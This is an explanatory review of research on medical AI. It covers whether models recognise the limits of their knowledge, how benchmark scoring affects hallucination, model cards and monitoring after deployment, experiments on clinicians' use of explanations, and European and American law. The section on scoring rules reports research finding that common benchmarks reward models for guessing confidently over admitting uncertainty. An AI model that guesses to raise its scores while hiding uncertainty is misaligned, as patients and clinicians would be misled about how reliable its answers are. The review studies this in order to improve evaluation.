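A language model can abstain in words, for example by replying that a question lacks the information needed to answer it. MetaMedQA tests this with multiple-choice medical questions, some of which omit the correct answer from the options or cannot be answered at all. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that models often failed to recognise when they had too little information, and had difficulty adjusting their confidence.

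Exam scores can hide this weakness. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote textbooks and exam questions about the Glianorex, an organ they invented. Memorised facts about real medicine can't help with these questions, so a model that does well without the textbooks must be using clues in the wording.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. It argues that awareness of limits involves several separate abilities. A model might give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, yet still choose a diagnosis when the question refers to a scan that isn't there. A hospital would need to test separately whether a model detects that the correct option is missing, detects that information is missing, and declines to answer.

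Models are also weak on unusual cases. A model trained on many copies of the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may give the familiar answer to an altered version. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used medical questions designed to exploit this tendency. Models including OpenAI's o1 and versions of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek did worse than physicians and were overconfident. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* describes a 2026 study of 21 models, which found that their reasoning was still limited at the first stage of diagnosis. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores may be out of date.

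In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with public weights. Disagreement between repeated answers exposed arbitrary errors but missed those that a model repeated confidently. Any method that looks for inconsistency will miss consistent mistakes, however strong the model is. The researchers recommend using disagreement to pick out answers for checking, and never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

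### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests lead models to guess instead of reporting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 72 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 72 if it answers "I don't know" to those 28, but 79 on average if it guesses. Developers who choose models by their test scores will therefore prefer the model that guesses.

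Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the guesser's average falls to 72 + 7 − 21 = 58 and the honest model wins. With a target of 75%, it costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3).

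The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, don't train models under both scoring rules to measure how much the choice matters. Changing the tests may not be enough either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks and adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

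Some errors arise in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at that stage should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern to learn from. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Confident falsehoods are still avoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state one. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, so better scoring would have an existing ability to reward.

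### Limits written down in advance

The methods so far check each case as it arrives. Developers can also list the patients and purposes a model doesn't suit before anyone uses it. A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results for different groups and known weaknesses.

Shmatko and colleagues state several such limits in their article on Delphi-2M. As a card, they might look like this:

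| Entry | Delphi-2M |
|---|---|
| Training data | 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers |
| Outside test | Danes aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016 |
| Not reliable for | Ages 80 and over, because of limited follow-up |
| Under-represented | People who are poorer, less educated or not white British |
| Known artefact | Predicted rates depend on which records were available |
| Unsuitable use | Deciding what to change to prevent disease |

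Nothing in Delphi-2M enforces the age limit. The model takes age as a continuous number, so it will calculate rates for an 85-year-old in the same format as for a 60-year-old. The Danish test doesn't show whether those rates are accurate, since it left out people who were already over 80. Stating the limit in an article protects only patients whose doctors have read it, but software could enforce the limit by withholding predictions from that age onward.

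Epic gives a written limit for its second sepsis model, advising hospitals to discard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. In the four-system test, this excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. An alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases there would catch only about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that they needed no alert, but a hospital that read only the AUC wouldn't know they had been excluded.

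### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, its predictions and the patients' outcomes. Inputs and predictions give the earliest warning. At Michigan, the number of alerts revealed a problem within weeks of the first COVID-19 admission, before anyone had measured the model's accuracy. Outcomes are better evidence but take longer to collect, which means ten years for a model that predicts ten-year risk of heart disease.

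Dutta and colleagues calculated their sepsis model's AUC every week for about 24 weeks and found no decline. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week across nine hospitals, but only about four in the two smallest, so a serious fault confined to those two could go unnoticed for months.

Alerts can also distort the outcomes that researchers use to check them. The four-system test counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient may count as a sepsis case only because of the alert, which will then look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced the second version, which makes a large distortion less likely. They still describe changes in doctors' behaviour as a problem with no standard solution.

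Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results. In their study of the pandemic alerts, Wong and colleagues say hospitals need to be able to assess alerts quickly and switch them off.

No combination of these methods can list every limit in advance. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million kinds of patient, most of which will be missing from any test. A detector can't respond to something that nobody records, such as a new chemical at a patient's workplace, and it may also fail on unfamiliar data. In 2018, nobody could have listed COVID-19 on a card for Epic's first model, but a card could have given the dates, hospitals and illnesses that the tests covered. A hospital could then have treated the model as untested on the new disease from the first patient.

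## Do explanations help clinicians, and should they be required?

Hospitals usually give a model's prediction to a clinician, who makes the final decision. An explanation is supposed to help the clinician follow the prediction when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers must compare clinicians who see both the prediction and an explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction. A comparison with clinicians who have no AI would mix the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the prediction.

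### Persuasion and judgment

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake. If a doctor and a model disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 100 patients, exactly one of them is right each time. If the model is right about 70 patients and the doctor gives way in 60% of cases, regardless of who is right, the final diagnosis is correct for 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 patients. If a persuasive explanation makes the doctor give way in 80% of cases, that number rises to 62. But if the model is right about only 30 patients, the same explanation lowers the number of correct diagnoses from 46 to 38.

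An experiment therefore needs cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in its title. But the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made participants more likely to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how clinicians respond to AI predictions, including those from a deliberately biased model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians worked from written cases with laboratory results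 and a chest X-ray. Two cases had no AI predictions, three had predictions from a standard model and three had predictions from the biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI.

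| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They could have reduced accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased predictions. Clinicians who saw a biased prediction with its heat map still did much worse than they had done on their own.

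A doctor who sees a map highlighting the bones still has to work out that the model is using age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. The experiment tested only this kind of explanation, on written cases, with models the researchers had made unusually bad.

### Other experiments

Other studies have tested different tasks and explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations showed parts of training images that the model had matched to the new image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists looked for skin cancer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with and without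 a saliency map.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. The first group had no AI, the second saw GPT-4's answer alone, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw its answer with step-by-step reasoning.

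| Task | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 79.9% balanced accuracy | 82.7% | Yes (p = 0.013) |
| Brain scans | 87.7% correct | 88.5% | No |
| Age of a fetus | Wrong by 15.7 days on average | 14.3 days | No (p = 0.6) |
| Radiology cases | 5.0 points above no AI | 12.2 points above no AI (step by step) | Yes (p = 0.040) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas the dermatologists recognised and the share of other lesions they correctly identified as not melanoma. On two of the tasks, most of the improvement came from the prediction. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, and the ultrasound estimates were wrong by 23.5 days.

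Individual clinicians also differed widely in how they responded to explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, though chance alone would produce some of this variation. In the ultrasound study, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. The participants were also unfamiliar with estimating a fetus's age by eye, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model.

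Better evidence is scarce. The review of imaging explanations rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### When GPT-4 was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues' data give only weak support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct a language model's errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own number of correct answers from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. That extra correct answer could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups.

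Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The step-by-step group still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant (94.0% compared with 89.6%). They point out that the second check leaves out the cases where the format mattered most.

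Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 are more revealing:

| GPT-4's output | Answer alone | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

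Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw five options, but about as often as those who saw the answer alone, which sometimes included a brief explanation. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong, which suggests they weren't checking the reasoning carefully. But the 30.4% comes from only four cases, and a newer model might make different mistakes.

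*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations had a stronger influence. They helped users when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. An explanation can also be correct when the advice is wrong, for example when it accurately describes a shadow on an X-ray but the diagnosis is wrong. Correct explanations of this kind misled users into agreeing with the advice. Explanations full of errors made users do worse even when the advice was right.

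### Trust and acceptance

Researchers often measure whether clinicians trust or accept a model's advice, which is easier than measuring whether they were right to accept it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. A hospital would want this effect only if the model were good, because accepting more advice from a bad model could harm patients.

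Explanations don't always increase trust. In the ultrasound study, they made clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but had no significant effect on trust in the model or reliance on it. By the end, participants' average comfort with the idea of using such software in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

Asking doctors whether an explanation influenced them may not help either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues had intensive-care doctors choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The study compared four conditions: no advice, information from other doctors, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with the importance of each feature. According to Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine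 relationship*, the AI influenced the doctors strongly, the explanations added no further influence, and the doctors' own reports of that influence didn't match what they did. By contrast, Nicolson and colleagues found that clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, but their study had only ten participants.

Some doctors trust models too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave an answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's advice. They corrected 139 of the 1,384 wrong answers for which the AI gave correct advice, and abandoned 82 of the 569 right answers for which it gave wrong advice. A more persuasive explanation might have helped this group overall, even if it didn't make bad advice easier to recognise.

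### Showing uncertainty

Showing a model's confidence could help clinicians decide when to check more carefully, but a review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies of its effect. In one, showing certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the model was highly certain, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. This is worrying because models can be wrong even when highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

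*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports 270 evaluations by nine physicians, who reviewed outlines that a model had drawn on scans of the spine. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and the time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have saved time by looking only at the doubtful areas, or by checking less. These figures can't show which, because they don't include the number of errors the physicians caught.

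Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether a model has helped them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a support system were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't follow the system's accuracy. The system's developers plan to display its certainty next to each suggestion, which will help only if that certainty is calibrated.

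### Is validation enough?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's prediction but not what the model detected there, so doctors assume it detected what they would have. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist quoted in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, complains that people choose the picture that "looks like what they wanted to see". Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on rigorous testing, at the hospitals that supplied the training data and elsewhere, and keep explanations mainly for developers. The experiment with biased models supports their doubts about heat maps.

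The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required an explanation for everything that works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless evidence shows that some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

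The comparison with lithium is fair only for models with similarly good evidence. Doctors can defend prescribing lithium because patients who take it do better than similar patients who don't. An AUC calculated from old records doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use the model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. Unlike lithium, a model can also stop working when a hospital buys a new scanner.

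Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit from what doctors do with a prediction. Suppose a black-box model identifies 90 of 100 patients who need treatment, but doctors act on half of its warnings, so 45 patients get treated. If a readable model identifies 80 and doctors act on three quarters of its warnings, 60 patients get treated. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban black boxes, and they add that the choice between accuracy and readability may seldom arise if Rudin is right that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.

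An accurate system does not necessarily improve its users' decisions. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On past calls, it recognised more cases than the dispatchers, who catch about 75%, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the software did not recognise a significantly larger share of cases than those without it. The dispatchers who had it rarely acted properly on its alerts, even though they knew how well it had performed.

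The alerts gave no reasons or confidence levels, but many were also false, so explanations might not have solved the problem. Explanations didn't change reliance in the ultrasound and intensive-care experiments, which suggests that adding them to the alerts wouldn't have been enough. Hatherley and colleagues are doubtful about explanations added after training and prefer models that are readable from the start. Their central claim is plausible but untested, because none of the experiments above compared a readable model with a more accurate black box or followed patients to see who recovered.

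### Errors, objections and consent

Other defenders want explanations for different purposes. One that Amann and colleagues list is finding flaws, such as a model's reliance on artefacts in its training data. Good examples include the heart rates recorded as zero in the pneumonia data and the effect of hospital records in Delphi-2M. In both cases, researchers had time and thousands of records to study. The experiment with biased models tested the much harder task of noticing a flaw from a few patients during an ordinary diagnosis, so its result doesn't count against explanations as a tool for developers. Giorgetti and colleagues also think current methods are better suited to checking a model's general behaviour than to explaining a single result.

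They also argue that patients need understandable information to make an informed choice, and that a doctor who can't interpret a prediction will struggle to discuss it with them. Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs to know which facts it relied on, since one might be wrong. Experiments on diagnostic accuracy don't test these claims, because a patient may be entitled to a reason even if the doctor's decision would have been the same without it.

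But an unfaithful explanation would give the patient a false basis for consent. Giorgetti and colleagues consider letting patients choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate readable system. They doubt that patients could make an informed choice while the systems lack proper validation.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a decision with serious consequences for them relies solely on automated processing. In the main cases where it allows such decisions, a person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Giorgetti and colleagues wrote that the required content of this information was unclear, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, the day before their article appeared.

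The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. Explaining how much the result would have changed if the data had been different might be enough, but a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

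If these rules applied to the woman in the PREDICT example, giving her the equation would not satisfy them. It might be enough to tell her that her estimate would have been 2.9% instead of 5.1% if she did not have diabetes, although this counterfactual explanation would not be medical advice.

The rules usually won't apply if a doctor weighs a risk estimate with other evidence before deciding. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision where lenders relied on it heavily. A hospital that followed a risk score almost automatically could face the same argument.

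The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output (Article 13) and to allow human oversight (Article 14). Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that the Act doesn't prescribe SHAP, heat maps or any other method. In practice, a manufacturer has to give hospitals usable instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and design the system so that staff can override it, but it doesn't have to give a reason for every prediction.

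These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in them. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that it covers only a limited list of uses and leaves out medical devices. The list does include software for pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. A patient diagnosed with the help of a neural network that reads X-rays would normally have no right to an explanation under this article.

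### American rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

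The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to describe the software's logic, data and test results in plain language. The developer of a calculator that displayed PREDICT's inputs, equation and supporting study could make a good case that it meets the review requirement. A network that reads X-rays can't be exempt from device regulation, however well its output is explained. Software that isn't exempt can still be sold if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices, and a black box can meet them with evidence that it is safe and effective. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

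The exemption depends on the idea that professionals will notice a bad recommendation if they can review the basis for it. The study of biased models gives a reason to doubt this, although it concerned X-ray software, which falls outside the exemption. Most of the harm remained even when clinicians could see that a model was relying on the wrong features.

The federal rule HTI-1 covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, these developers have had to let users see 31 items about each tool, much like a model card. The items include its purpose, inputs, unsuitable uses, fairness checks, performance and external validation. The rule doesn't require developers to explain any patient's result, and it lets them state that information on external validation is not available.

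In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these model-card requirements as part of a broader rule called HTI-5. If the department makes this change final, a hospital choosing a sepsis model will have to get the test results through its contract with the supplier or test the model itself.
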